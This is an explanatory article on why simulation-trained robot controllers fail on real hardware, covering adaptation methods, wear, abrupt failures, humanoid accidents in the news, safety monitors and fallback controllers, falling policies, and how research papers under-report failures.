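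Some commands are impossible for any policy. *Energy-Efficient Arm Reaching for a Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an arm intended for picking apples. When the researchers drew targets from the nominal picking area, only about 30% were within reach. The arm's closest possible position missed the others by a median of about 10 cm, more than the 4 cm tolerance. When they used only reachable targets, the real arm succeeded in all 30 trials. A low success rate on the original targets could easily have been mistaken for a reality gap.

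Differences between simulated and real physics can also put a controller in situations it didn't encounter in training. In *Should We Learn Contact-Rich Manipulation Policies from Sampling-Based Planners?* (2024), a robot hand succeeded in 15 of 24 trials on each of two versions of a task. In the most common failure, the object landed in a position absent from the training data and the policy couldn't recover. This happened in simulation too, but more often on hardware. The researchers think the reality gap is the likely reason, since slightly different contacts can move an object to an unfamiliar position.

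### Inferring conditions from recent motion

Kumar and colleagues' method, Rapid Motor Adaptation, lets a policy adjust to conditions it can't measure directly. For example, a robot moves less in response to a given command when it carries a heavy load, so its recent motion contains information about the load.

Training has two stages. The simulator knows the load, friction, motor strength and other conditions, which together form a list of 17 numbers, e. One network, μ, compresses this list into eight numbers, z, and the policy π learns to use them:

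z = μ(e)

action = π(state, previous action, z)

On the real robot, e is unknown. In the second stage, another network, φ, therefore learns to estimate z from the last half second of motion:

ẑ = φ(last 50 states and actions)

Training minimises the squared difference between ẑ and z. Both networks then run on the robot without further training. The policy acts 100 times a second and the estimate updates 10 times a second.

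In simulated tests, this method succeeded in 73.5% of runs, compared with 62.4% for ordinary domain randomization and 76.2% for a policy that received the true z. To limit damage, the researchers compared it on the robot only with the manufacturer's controller and the same policy with adaptation switched off. Switching adaptation off put the policy at a severe disadvantage because it had learned to rely on z. The advantage over ordinary randomization was therefore shown only in simulation.

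The simulated test ranges were slightly wider than the training ranges. For example, loads went up to 7 kg instead of 6. If the simulator drew each value uniformly and independently, about nine in ten test environments had at least one value outside its training range. But all the values varied at the same time, so the results don't show which of them hurts a policy's performance most.

Adaptation is less reliable when a change has no counterpart in training. Kumar and colleagues varied motor strength by up to 10% either way. If a motor lost a third of its strength, the adaptation module φ might produce the same estimate as for a heavy load, and the policy's response might or might not help. Play in the gears would be even harder to identify, because none of the conditions varied in training represents it. Half a second of motion also gives little warning of a motor that will overheat in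 ten minutes, or of a sudden drop ahead. Kumar and colleagues report that sudden falls on stairs sometimes caused failures.

Estimating z is harder on two-legged robots. *Adapting Rapid Motor Adaptation for Bipedal Robots* (2022) found that recent motion usually wasn't enough to estimate it precisely. Further training in simulation on φ's imperfect estimates taught the policy to tolerate their errors.

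Some recent systems, such as the drone with the voltage input, measure the changing condition directly. This works well only if the measurement is accurate. In a simulation with a full battery, Sánchez Roncero and colleagues gave their policy a voltage recording from a nearly empty one, and its circle tracking became substantially worse.

A controller can also take motor temperature as an input. *Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot* (2026) reports that its policy kept every motor below the temperature limit with a 3 kg load. However, the robot walked cautiously even when the motors were cool, which made slopes and stairs harder. *Learning to Balance Motor Thermal Safety and Quadrupedal Locomotion Performance* (2026) tries to avoid this by training a normal walking policy first, then a second policy that adjusts the first one's commands as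 the motors warm up.

### Does wear matter less than people assume?

There is some evidence that simulation-trained policies can tolerate wear and faults. ANYmal's policies kept working for more than three months without retraining, and the DeXtreme policies worked with a faulty thumb. Engineers have also traced failures to causes other than wear. *How Agility Robotics crosses the Sim2Real gap with NVIDIA Isaac Lab* (Velagapudi, 2024) describes a six-month search for the reason the humanoid Digit slipped on real floors but not in simulation. His team found simplified foot geometry, errors in how the simulated actuators and transmissions passed on energy, and numerical instability in the simulated linkages. Velagapudi doesn't mention wear. But the slipping affected some of the team's earlier policies in this simulator, so it was a poor test of how aging affects a robot.

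Many experiments also keep wear out of the results. The DeXtreme team rested and repaired its hand between trials. In *Learning Purely Tactile In-Hand Manipulation with a Torque-Controlled Hand* (2022), researchers stopped a successful run after nearly 16 minutes and 46 rotations of a cube to limit wear on the hardware, whereas a warehouse robot would have to keep running.

Wear is therefore probably a minor cause of failure in short tests on well-maintained robots, but these studies provide little evidence about robots that work every day. Research on adaptation methods doesn't fill this gap either. Kumar and colleagues list wear among the changes a walking robot must handle, but their hardware tests varied the load and the ground, not the condition of the joints. To measure the effect of wear, researchers could run the same policy on two robots of the same model, one new and one with a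 known number of working hours, and then swap the worn parts between them.

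## Gradual decline, sudden failure and fallback control

A worn joint may make a walking robot slightly less accurate, or it may make the robot fall over. To find out which to expect, engineers can increase one mismatch between the simulator and the hardware, such as a delay or a heavier load, and plot the controller's performance against it. The plot shows whether performance drops a little with each small increase (gradual decline) or stays nearly level and then collapses within a narrow range (sudden failure).

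### Why rooms get cool and robots fall over

Heating mostly fails gradually. Suppose a simulated heater keeps a room 20 °C warmer than the outdoors, but the real heater delivers 10% less heat at the same power setting. The room settles 2 °C too cool. With 11% less, it would be 2.2 °C too cool. The occupants notice, as they did in the Indiana house, and can turn the heating up.

Balancing is less forgiving. Treat a robot's body as a mass at height h, and suppose the robot can shift the point where its weight presses on the floor by up to a distance b, about half the length of a foot. A push sets the body moving at speed v, and the controller reacts after a delay T. The robot can recover without taking a step only if

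v ≤ b × ω × e^(−ωT), where ω = √(g/h)

and g is the acceleration due to gravity. With h = 0.7 m and b = 0.1 m, the limit is 0.31 metres per second at a delay of 50 ms and 0.29 at 70 ms. A push of 0.3 metres per second is therefore harmless at the shorter delay and knocks the robot over at the longer one. Correcting the delay afterwards won't get the robot off the floor.

Average results can hide this threshold. Each push in this model ends in either a recovery or a fall, but if the pushes were spread evenly from 0 to 0.4 metres per second, the success rate would decline smoothly, from 94% with no delay to 78% at 50 ms and 64% at 100 ms.

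Sudden failure is more likely when a feedback loop has a small stability margin, meaning that a little extra delay or gain makes it oscillate. Stiff joints also make a bad command more dangerous. If a target angle is wrong by 0.2 radians, a PD loop with a Kp of 200 Nm per radian applies 40 Nm of unwanted torque, while one with a Kp of 40 applies 8 Nm. Soft joints give way when a foot hits something unexpected, but they sag more under load.

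Whether the machine can simply stop also matters. A four-wheeled rover or a four-legged robot with all its feet on the ground is stable at rest, but a drone in the air or a humanoid in mid-stride has to keep making corrections.

Many policy networks compute piecewise linear functions, so their outputs can keep growing as the inputs move away from the training data. A final layer that limits the output prevents enormous commands, but a command within the limits can still be wrong. Aljalbout and colleagues also note that in chaotic situations, an overfitted policy may fail unpredictably after a slight change in starting conditions.

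### Three public accidents

Several humanoids have failed abruptly on video. In July 2025, a video posted by Cix Liv of REK, a robot-combat company, showed a Unitree H1 thrashing while it hung from a crane, until the whole apparatus crashed down near technicians. In *'Fighter' humanoid robot thrashes violently, sparking safety fears* (Ngo, 2025), Liv blamed human error, saying "we ran a full body policy while the feet weren't touching the ground". Nobody had independently verified the footage, and Unitree did not reply to Fox News before the deadline for *Viral rogue robot sparks new AI safety fears*.

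Liv's explanation is plausible. If a policy has trained only with the robot's feet on the ground, moving the legs of a hanging robot won't correct its tilt as the policy learned to expect. But the statement omits which policy was used, how REK obtained it, and whether it came from a simulator. It also omits whether anyone was steering, which is possible because REK develops remote control for fighting robots. Running the same policy on a simulated H1 with its feet off the ground would help test the explanation.

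Another H1 had thrashed on a crane in May 2025. Ngo places the incident in a Chinese factory. Antena 3's *Un robot umanoid cu inteligență artificială a devenit agresiv*, which seems to describe the same event, calls it a public demonstration and reports that the organisers blamed a safety cable attached to the robot's head. The cable had supposedly disturbed the balance algorithms. This explanation is second-hand and comes without data.

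In August 2026, a robot practising a sprint in Beijing for the World Humanoid Robot Games ran past the finish line at high speed, hit a cushioned wall, stumbled backwards and fell in a shower of sparks. Landymore (2026), in *This Has to Be the Most Amazing Robot Death We've Ever Seen*, could not independently confirm the video but noted that several camera angles suggested it was real. NDTV (2026) reports that organisers had put up the wall because earlier robots had overshot the track.

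Neither report names the robot's maker or quotes its team. Without the robot's logs, we can't tell whether anyone commanded it to stop, whether its controller could brake from that speed, or whether that controller was trained in simulation. The track may have been too short, since Landymore describes a new Unitree robot that also failed to slow down in time and hit an electrical box.

On 22 October 2026, a Unitree H2-X lost its lower right leg during a side flip at a conference in Hangzhou, one day after the model's launch. World Journal's *更能打？宇樹機器人發布次日斷腿 網嘲「守護不了自己」* (2026) reports that the robot lost its balance and fell heavily on one side, with what looked like sparks near the knee. Lebanon 24's *روبوت يستعرض مهاراته القتالية… فتُخلع ساقه أمام الجمهور!* (2026), relaying the technology site TechNode, also says the loss of balance came first. HK01's *宇樹科技機械人大型奔現翻車！宣傳片踢凹車門 現場騰空自爆飛腳* says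 instead that the robot collapsed because its leg had broken.

A broken leg could have caused the fall or resulted from it. World Journal reports that Unitree had given no public explanation, and that a defective part and a control error both remained possible. Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, spoke at the conference that day about moving robots from demonstrations to real work, but the remarks reported by Mint (2026) were about the industry in general. HK01 suggests that a sensor delay of just 5 ms could have overloaded the leg, but it cites no measurement from the robot.

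How Unitree produced the side flip is also unknown. Asianet Newsable's *Unitree H2-X Humanoid Robot Can Do Kung Fu, Flip in the Air* notes that even the moves in the launch video could have been autonomous, remote-controlled or pre-programmed. Novyny.LIVE's *Chinese humanoid robot performs first side flip* reports that Unitree's smaller G1 was trained in Nvidia's Isaac simulator, but the H2-X may have been trained differently.

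### Tethers and command limits

Engineers often attach a legged robot to an overhead frame with a rope for the first runs of a new policy. The rope should be slack enough that the robot carries its own weight, and short enough to catch it before it hits the floor. The robot's feet should be on the ground before anyone starts the policy, unless the policy was trained for hanging.

The frame also has to be strong. If a robot of weight W drops a distance d before the rope tightens, the peak force is roughly

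W × (1 + √(1 + 2d/s))

where s is how far the rope stretches under the robot's weight at rest. For a 47 kg robot like the H1, a 10 cm drop onto a rope that stretches 1 cm produces about 2,600 N, more than five times the robot's weight. Ropes can cause falls as well. Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeFall*, deliberately used one to bring down a G1 running at 3 metres per second.

Once the robot is off the tether, limits on its commands can reduce the damage from a bad output. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) tested speed limits on a small rover in a corridor. The rover's policy had been trained in simulation and needed no further training on the hardware. Separate software read the laser scanner and capped the speed at 1.5 metres per second near an obstacle and 1 metre per second closer in. At the shortest distance, it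 stopped the rover until a person allowed it to continue.

The researchers drove the rover towards a wall at close to its top speed of 3 metres per second, and it stopped in time. When they threw a cardboard box into its path, the software triggered a stop within one 100 ms scan. They also doubled the policy's commands, which raised its maximum speed from 1 to 2 metres per second. The rover still finished the 20-metre course, but it weaved more and the limits slowed it down. Nesti and colleagues think this happened because the policy had never trained at that speed.

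They describe individual runs but give no collision rate. They chose the distances by experiment on one slippery floor, so a different surface might require new ones. They kept the distances at the rover's sides short because longer ones would have caused many unnecessary stops in a two-metre corridor.

Torque limits can create a new mismatch between simulation and hardware. In the balance model above, a 35 kg robot needs about 34 Nm at its ankles to shift its weight by the full 10 cm. A safety limit of 20 Nm reduces that shift to about 6 cm. Even with no delay, the largest push the robot can withstand without stepping then falls from 0.37 to 0.22 metres per second. This is only a calculation, but it shows how a limit meant to protect the hardware could cause a fall. Engineers can avoid the mismatch by putting the same limit in the simulator.

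### Detecting trouble early enough

A monitor checks whether the robot has entered a state that the policy probably can't handle. In *SafeFall*, a small neural network uses the G1's tilt, rotation and joint movements to predict whether a fall has become unavoidable. To train it, Meng and colleagues generated 81,920 simulated falls, caused by pushes, slips, obstacles, excessive sensor noise, delays of up to 200 ms, and joints much stiffer or softer than in the policy's training.

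There is no exact moment when a stumble becomes a fall. The researchers labelled the first two thirds of each recording as safe and a short period before impact as falling, and ignored the time between. Lengthening the falling period gave earlier warnings but more false alarms in simulation:

| Period labelled as falling | Stable states wrongly flagged | Average warning before impact |
|---|---|---|
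| Last 0.1 seconds | 0.04% | 0.29 seconds |
| Last 0.2 seconds | 0.06% | 0.41 seconds |
| Last 0.4 seconds | 0.16% | 0.70 seconds |

Even a false-alarm rate of 0.06% may be too high. The monitor runs 50 times a second, so if the errors were independent, it would raise a false alarm about every 33 seconds. Errors probably come in clusters, and ordinary walking is easier to classify than the disturbed walking in the test, so the real interval should be longer. On the robot, the monitor raised no false alarms during controlled pushes, but the paper doesn't give the number of pushes.

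The monitor also depends on the walking policy. When Meng and colleagues switched to a policy with a different gait, they had to retrain the monitor. A team that updates its walking policy but keeps the old monitor could get false alarms or miss real falls.

### Switching to a simpler controller

In the Simplex architecture, a monitor that detects trouble switches control from a high-performance policy to a simpler, better-understood controller. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) points out that this fallback controller can guarantee safety only if it takes over within its recoverable region, the states from which it can still avoid disaster.

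For a rover whose fallback is to brake at a rate a, the recoverable states satisfy

distance to obstacle > v × T + v² / 2a

where v is the speed and T is the time needed to switch. At 3 metres per second, with braking of 3 metres per second squared, the rover needs 1.5 metres to stop. A 100 ms delay in switching adds 30 cm. If the monitor waits until the obstacle is 1.6 metres away, the fallback controller will work correctly and the rover will still crash.

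Nesti and colleagues tested the same architecture on a real Furuta pendulum, which balances a pole on the end of a rotating arm. The main controller was a small neural network trained in simulation, and the fallback was a conventional linear controller. The monitor combined the angles and speeds, written as a list x, into one number:

instability = xᵀPx

where P is a table of weights calculated from a model of the pendulum. Below 1, the model predicts that the fallback can restore balance. When a strong push took the number past 1, the monitor switched to the fallback, which steadied the pole. It returned control to the network only when the number fell below 0.1, so that the two controllers didn't keep alternating.

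The network's commands had to arrive within 4 ms. In 10,000 measurements, the slowest took 3.976 ms, leaving almost no margin. The monitor could also switch to fallback control solely because a command was missing.

This design has two admitted weaknesses. First, a very bad command could push the pendulum out of the recoverable region before the monitor's next check. Predicting one step ahead would help, but the researchers left it out because of limited time and computing power. They report that the problem never occurred in extensive experiments. Second, the recoverable region comes from a model, so it has its own reality gap. The researchers checked the region's boundary in simulation with parameters varied by 5% and found no errors, but this check doesn't cover larger differences or effects missing from the model.

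Walking robots need a more capable fallback than a brake. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion* (2022), Yang, Zhang and colleagues gave a four-legged robot a recovery policy that took over whenever the policy being trained was about to break a safety constraint. On the real robot, training with this protection improved energy efficiency by 34% and made the feet land 40.9% closer together in a task that rewarded a narrow gait. These figures show that the robot could still learn with the fallback in place, but they don't measure how many falls it prevented.

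Switching can also cause problems. A system can become unstable when it alternates between two controllers that are each stable on their own. *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair* (2020) also found that adding a safety controller could greatly reduce performance. In *Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine*, Cao, Mao and colleagues (2024) keep the fallback in charge for a minimum time after each switch to it, so that the robot returns to a safe state before switching back. They also run both controllers continuously, so the fallback's command is ready when the monitor triggers a switch.

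*Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) mixes the two commands instead of switching abruptly:

command = (1 − λ) × policy command + λ × safe command

λ, the fallback controller's weight in the blend, rises with the danger and jumps to 1 if the monitor predicts an imminent violation. Blending avoids many sudden changes, but combining two reasonable commands can produce an unreasonable one. If one controller would pass an obstacle on the left and the other on the right, the average of their commands leads straight into it.

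### Falling with less damage

When a humanoid can't be kept upright, its controller can still affect how it lands. *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that people, who protect the head first and may sacrifice an arm, are a poor model for robots, because a broken wrist or knee can also put the whole machine out of service.

Meng and colleagues trained a separate falling policy for the G1. The reward penalised overloaded joints and contact forces, with contact forces weighted at 1,000 for fragile parts such as the head and hands and 0.5 for sturdy ones such as the torso and elbows. The policy learned to lower the pelvis, brace with the elbows and turn the hands away from the floor. It sometimes rotated the waist by 180 degrees, which no person could do.

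They compared it in more than 5,000 simulated falls with three simpler responses. One left the walking policy running, and another held the robot in an upright standing pose. The third was damping mode, in which the motors only resist movement:

| Response to a fall | Peak contact force | Peak joint torque | Contact with fragile parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the walking policy running | 4,036 N | 613 Nm | 99% |
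| Hold a standing pose | 3,132 N | 402 Nm | 82% |
| Damping mode | 3,138 N | 304 Nm | 56% |
| Falling policy | 1,279 N | 132 Nm | 0.7% |

The paper's headline reductions of 68% in contact force and 78% in joint torque are relative to the walking policy. The reductions are 59% and 57% relative to damping mode, a more sensible alternative.

On the real G1, the measured peak impulse was 22% lower than in damping mode, at 286 newton-seconds instead of 367. This is consistent with the 18% reduction in simulation, but it doesn't confirm the much larger reductions in force. Impulse is force multiplied by time, so a longer, softer landing can greatly reduce the peak force while changing the impulse much less. The absolute values are also puzzling, because Novyny.LIVE gives the G1's weight as 35 kg, and an impulse of 286 newton-seconds would change the speed of a robot that heavy by about 8 metres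 per second, far more than a fall from standing should.

A falling policy can do harm if the monitor gives a false alarm, because it will throw a stable robot to the floor. Meng and colleagues also say their policy works reliably only on flat or nearly flat ground. Falls on stairs and ledges often cause the worst damage, and the robot would need vision to choose a safe way to fall there.

Padding offers some protection whichever way the robot lands. *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (2026) combines soft protectors with a policy that learned to land on them, and reports repeated falls without structural damage. Ordinary reinforcement learning often failed to find a stable solution, so the researchers trained the policy to imitate example motions.

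The robot then has to get up. ANYmal got up from all nine positions tested, using a separate recovery policy. *A Kung Fu Athlete Bot That Can Do It All Day* (2026) trains one policy for both acrobatics and recovery, so the robot doesn't have to switch policies. Published success rates can be misleading here too. UA.News' *Swiss researchers have taught a humanoid robot to climb ladders* describes a G1 that recovered from falls in real demonstrations, but the article's 92.5% success rate comes from simulated obstacle courses.

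### Do learned policies fail more gracefully?

A learned policy may need rescuing less often than a conventional controller. Velagapudi argues this for Digit, whose conventional controller calculates each step from a simplified model of the robot. When Digit loses its footing, it may not be able to detect whether something is pushing it, its leg is caught, or its feet are slipping. A policy trained on many kinds of stumbles can learn a response that works for several of them. Velagapudi presents a chart from Agility as showing that the learned controller is much better than the conventional one at recovering from stumbles.

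Load tests by Kumar and colleagues support the same conclusion, since their policy still worked with loads that made the manufacturer's controller sag. But Velagapudi gives no success rates, and he doesn't say whether the stumbles in the chart were simulated or real, or how much effort went into tuning the conventional controller to handle them. Learned policies can also fail badly, as some did on Digit when the robot slipped on real floors.

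The pendulum experiment provides limited hardware evidence for the opposing view. Its network had trained with random pushes, but after a strong push, the linear controller restored balance. However, the recoverable region was a cautious estimate, so the monitor may have intervened while the network could still have recovered by itself.

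## What published reports leave out

Gaps in published reports make it hard to tell how often simulation-trained controllers fail. For example, Velagapudi's comparison of Digit's two controllers did not include success rates. Teams never test some controllers on hardware, and they publish nothing about others that fail there. Published papers can also include failures that their success rates don't count. Reviewers have counted the studies that stop at simulation and the papers that omit trial numbers, but the number of unpublished failures is unknown.

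### Studies that stop at the simulator

The clearest figures come from building control, where Wang and Hong (2020), in *Reinforcement learning for building controls*, reviewed studies that used reinforcement learning and found that only 11% of the applications were in real buildings. They blamed slow, data-hungry training, doubts about security and robustness, and controllers that adapt poorly to new buildings. *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2026) reports that most reinforcement learning studies of networked systems more generally, including traffic signals and railways, also stay in simulation.

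Reinforcement learning has been tested very little in homes. Before their own trial in Indiana, Mulayim and colleagues knew of four peer-reviewed field trials in residential buildings, which lasted 43 days in total. Simulation-trained controllers were tested for 40 of those days, far less than one heating season.

Learned controllers for robot hands are tested on hardware much more often. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* reviews 113 papers on learned control of multi-fingered hands and finds that 89 report an experiment on a real robot. The share may be lower among the 54 papers that used simulation-trained policies, because teams that train from human demonstrations have often recorded them on a robot and so already have one to test on.

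Some teams that publish only simulated results may have tried their controller on hardware and seen it fail. Others may not have a robot, or may be studying a question that a simulator can answer. The papers can't show how many teams left out a hardware failure, but a survey could ask the teams whether they ever tried the controller on a real machine.

### Failed attempts that never appear

Other fields have better evidence that failures go unpublished. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) cites a comparison of standard psychology papers with registered reports, which a journal agrees to publish before anyone knows the results. Positive results appeared in 96% of the standard papers and 44% of the registered reports. Researchers may save their riskier ideas for registered reports, which could explain some of the difference, but it is too large to ignore.

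The same paper describes a review closer to robotics, covering 82 articles that used machine learning to solve equations for fluid flow. Of these articles, 93% claimed to beat standard numerical methods, but 79% of those claims relied on weak baselines. The reviewers concluded that researchers rarely publish when machine learning performs worse. Researchers who test controllers for buildings face a similar temptation to use weak baselines, because a badly designed set of rules is easy to beat.

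*A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences* (2012) describes a hypothetical case in which ten teams try the same promising idea. Eight get disappointing results and publish nothing, while the other two report that the idea works better than existing methods. Chance alone can produce this pattern in robot trials. Suppose ten teams each run ten trials of a policy whose true success rate is 50%. On average, 1.7 of the teams will see seven or more successes. If only those teams publish, their reports will look like independent confirmation of a 70% success rate.

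Springer Nature surveyed 11,069 researchers in all fields about null results in 2024. According to its report, *The state of null results*, 53% had obtained results that didn't support their hypothesis. Of those, 68% had shared such results in some form, but only 30% had submitted them to a journal. People who care about the subject were probably more likely to answer, so the true rates of sharing may be lower. The survey gives no separate figures for robotics.

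Researchers worry that publishing a failure will harm their reputation, and many don't know where to submit one. Only 15% of those surveyed knew of a journal that encourages null results. But among 1,228 researchers whose latest paper on such results had been accepted, 72% reported a benefit and 20% reported a harm or a concern, mostly about their reputation or career. One engineer in Finland heard from someone who had cancelled a similar study after reading the engineer's paper.

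A few venues invite negative results. *Position* (2024), which argues for publishing them in machine learning, lists a workshop and an online journal for language processing. *Perspectives on Negative Research Results in Pervasive Computing* (2022) came out of a workshop on failures in networked and wearable devices. In robotics, Robohub's *The importance of research reproducibility in robotics* welcomed *IEEE Robotics & Automation Magazine*'s decision to accept articles on reproducibility. That policy helps researchers who repeat a published experiment, but a failed transfer is often not a repeat of one.

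Publishing every failure wouldn't be useful. Other teams learn very little from a robot that falls over because two joints are swapped, and an undiagnosed fall may have a similar cause. *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies* suggests reporting negative results inside large comparisons of several methods. For hardware, this would mean running many policies on the same robot and publishing all the scores, including those of the policies that fell.

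### Reporting the best of ten policies

A team can overstate its results without hiding a single trial of the policy it reports. Suppose it trains ten policies, each with a true success rate of 50%, and gives each one ten trials on the robot. The expected number of successes for the best-scoring policy is

E[best] = Σₖ [ 1 − F(k)¹⁰ ], for k from 0 to 9

where F(k) is the probability that one policy gets k successes or fewer. The sum comes to about 7.4. There is also a 43% chance that at least one policy scores eight or more. If the team reports only the top score, readers will think the policy works about three times in four.

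Testing fewer policies or testing each one for longer reduces the exaggeration. The best of three such policies averages 6.3 successes in ten trials. With ten policies and 100 trials each, the best averages about 58%. The simplest remedy is to test the chosen policy again. In ten new trials, the winner from this example would average five successes.

Policies differ in quality, so the top scorer is often a good one, but its score will tend to be too high because luck helped it win. The Neuroflight drone illustrates a different problem. Its research group later wrote that only one of dozens of policies had been controllable in flight. That policy could fly, so luck in the trials doesn't explain its success, but anyone planning to use the training method would need to know that it usually failed.

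How a team selects its policy also affects the apparent gap between simulated and hardware performance. If it picks the policy with the best hardware score, that score will be too high and the gap will look too small. If it picks the policy with the best simulated score and reports the same simulated runs, that score will be too high and the gap will look too large. Testing the chosen policy in new trials, both in simulation and on hardware, avoids the problem.

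Repeated attempts with one policy can mislead in the same way. A policy with a true success rate of 50% has a 17% chance of seven or more successes in ten trials. Suppose the team blames a poor set of trials on the lighting, moves a lamp and starts again, up to five sets in all. If the lamp makes no difference, the chance of getting at least one set with seven or more successes is

1 − 0.828⁵ ≈ 0.61

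Moving the lamp may have been sensible, and the team may honestly regard the earlier sets as practice. Readers can judge this only if the paper reports the move, the earlier sets, and when the team planned to stop.

### Failures missing from published success rates

Many papers don't include enough information to count the failures. Of the 89 robot-hand papers with a hardware experiment, 19 don't state the number of trials, according to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*. Among those that report trials per condition, the most common number is ten, so a success rate near 50% is uncertain by about 30 percentage points either way. About two thirds of papers from 2025 onwards state a trial count, compared with three fifths of earlier ones, but the typical count hasn't grown.

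These figures come from one independent researcher, who used a language model to help extract details from the papers. The extraction may have missed trial counts that some papers did report, so the number of papers that omitted one may be below 19. The survey also includes policies trained from human demonstrations, so it doesn't measure how well people report simulation-trained controllers in particular.

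Even a stated count depends on what the researchers call a success. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) describe a robot that poured ice from a cup into a sink, hesitated above the table, then put the cup down and tipped it over. Of the three researchers watching, two called this a failure and one a success. The paper recommends writing the success criterion before the trials begin, in enough detail to settle such cases, and having someone who didn't write it score the trials.

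The definition of success can hide failures. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* attributes a 94% success rate for passing an object between two simulated robot hands to scoring that counted unresolved collisions as successes, even though the object had passed through the giver's hand. This can't happen on a real robot, and the study didn't use one, so the 94% is a poor prediction of how the policy would do on hardware.

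Starting positions also affect the reported success rate. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested a shirt-folding policy from five starting positions, with five runs each. It succeeded in all 15 runs from three of the positions but in only 3 of 10 from the other two, for an overall rate of 72%. A paper could have accurately reported 100% by using only the three easy positions, or 30% by using only the two hard ones.

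Teams may also discard runs or help the robot. If a robot succeeds in 12 of 20 runs and the team excludes four failures as hardware faults, the success rate rises from 60% to 75%. Excluding a run may be fair if a cable broke before the policy did anything, but not if the policy's jitter broke the cable. Someone who nudges an object back into reach may turn a failure into a success. A paper can report one rate for all runs and another for runs without faults or help.

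### What ablations reveal

Robotics papers do report many failures, mostly in ablations. For example, ANYmal fell when its controller was trained with other actuator models, and OpenAI's block-turning hand scored low when its controller was trained without randomization. Much of the best evidence about why controllers fail on hardware comes from experiments like these.

Ablations test weakened versions of a method, and their failures make the full method look better. Teams have less reason to publish when the full method fails and they can't find a fix. Ablations therefore show what can go wrong much better than they show how often it does. If five of a paper's six policies fail because the researchers removed something from each, that doesn't mean five in six ordinary attempts fail.

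Some teams have published their own failures. Zhang and colleagues reported that their arm never reached its target with a real camera, and Mulayim and colleagues reported that occupants complained and that the team had to abandon a controller. No one has counted the similar failures that researchers left unpublished.

A better estimate of how many failures go unpublished would need a list of attempts that was written before anyone knew the results. Laboratories could register each hardware test in advance, as psychologists do with registered reports, and reviewers could later check how many of those tests appeared in papers. Logs from a shared robot that many teams use remotely could provide the same information. A survey of laboratories would be quicker but less reliable, because people may forget failed policies or disagree on what counts as a separate attempt.

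### Why companies stay quiet

Companies have plausible reasons to say less than universities do. Details of a failure could help a competitor, worry customers or investors, or become evidence in an injury claim. The company may also not yet know the cause. Unitree had given no public explanation when the press reported that its H2-X had lost a leg on stage, and any of these reasons could apply.

Companies sometimes describe failures they have fixed. Agility wrote about its six-month search for the reason Digit slipped, and Menlo explained why Asimov shook at startup. These accounts leave out the problems that nobody has solved, so a collection of them would make hardware failures seem easier to diagnose than they are.

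Legal reporting duties fill little of this gap because they mostly concern harm to people and property. In the United States, employers must report work-related deaths, amputations and hospital admissions to the federal workplace safety regulator. Operators of small drones must report a crash that seriously injures someone or does more than $500 of damage to property other than the drone. Neither rule covers a humanoid that breaks its own leg or a drone that destroys only itself. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, relies on submissions and news coverage, so a fall on video is far more likely to reach it than one in a closed laboratory.

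### What a usable report contains

A reader who wants to judge a claim of successful transfer needs seven pieces of information:

| What to report | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Every policy tried on the hardware, and how the team chose the one it reports | A lucky or exceptional policy looks typical |
| Trials per condition, discarded runs and human interventions | Readers can't recalculate the success rate |
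| The rule for stopping the trials | The team may have stopped after a good run |
| The same policy's result in simulation, with the same success test | Nobody can calculate the performance gap |
| A competent baseline, tested under the same conditions | An easy task or a weak rival looks like progress |
| The state of the hardware, including repairs, wear and dates | A change in the robot looks like a change in the policy |
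| The number of failures of each type | Engineers don't know what to fix |

The simulated result has to come from the same policy as the hardware result, because a policy can perform better or worse on hardware than in simulation. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* cites a policy that succeeded in 6 of 50 simulated trials and 47 of 50 real ones. A team that tested it only in simulation would probably have discarded it.

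The date and surroundings of a test can matter as much as repairs. Kress-Gazit's group had a shirt-folding policy that succeeded in 13 of 20 runs from four of the original starting positions. After the group reorganised its laboratory, the policy failed in all eight runs from the same four positions. If the reorganisation had made no difference, a result this uneven would occur about 0.2% of the time. The researchers suspect that the new surroundings differed too much from those in the training data. They could detect the change because they had recorded the starting positions and reused them.

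The group's paper also includes an example report on two policies that place an energy bar on a tray. One succeeded in 13 of 20 runs and the other in 14, so the success rates don't show which is better. The failures are more informative. The first policy failed to grasp the bar or dropped it too early in six of its seven failures. The second picked up the bar every time, but in its six failures it moved away from the tray or put the bar somewhere else. An engineer would therefore work on the first policy's grasp and the second's placement.

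The report gives the number of runs on each of the two test days, shows the starting positions and states what counted as a success. The researchers alternated the two policies without telling the evaluator which was running, so changes in the room or the evaluator's expectations were less likely to favour one policy. These policies learned from human demonstrations, but a report on a simulation-trained controller would also need the simulated results.

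Readers who want to reproduce the work also need the exact software. The survey *Physical AI* lists the versions of the model and code, the action interface and the timing among the details to document. Even with the published code, readers can't always tell what the researchers ran. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* compared 63 papers with their released code and found that in eight, the stated training objective differed from the one in the code. In one case, a reward term had a weight of 0.1 in the paper and zero in the code.

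Comparing two policies on three tasks with the protocol proposed in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* would take 942 real runs, or about 16 hours at one minute per run, not counting repairs. Nobody has yet tried it in full. Sequential tests, whose stopping rule accounts for repeated looks at the data, can reduce the number of runs. *Physical AI* cites one that needed up to 32% fewer trials than other methods of the same accuracy.

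*A Survey on Reproducibility by Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) acknowledges that some experiments are too slow to repeat many times. A heating trial may take a whole winter. But most of the information in the table takes little effort to record during the trials. A team that has time for only ten runs can still publish a spreadsheet with one row per run, giving the date, policy version, starting position, interventions and outcome. Readers could then recount the successes under a stricter definition and combine the runs with later ones from the same robot.
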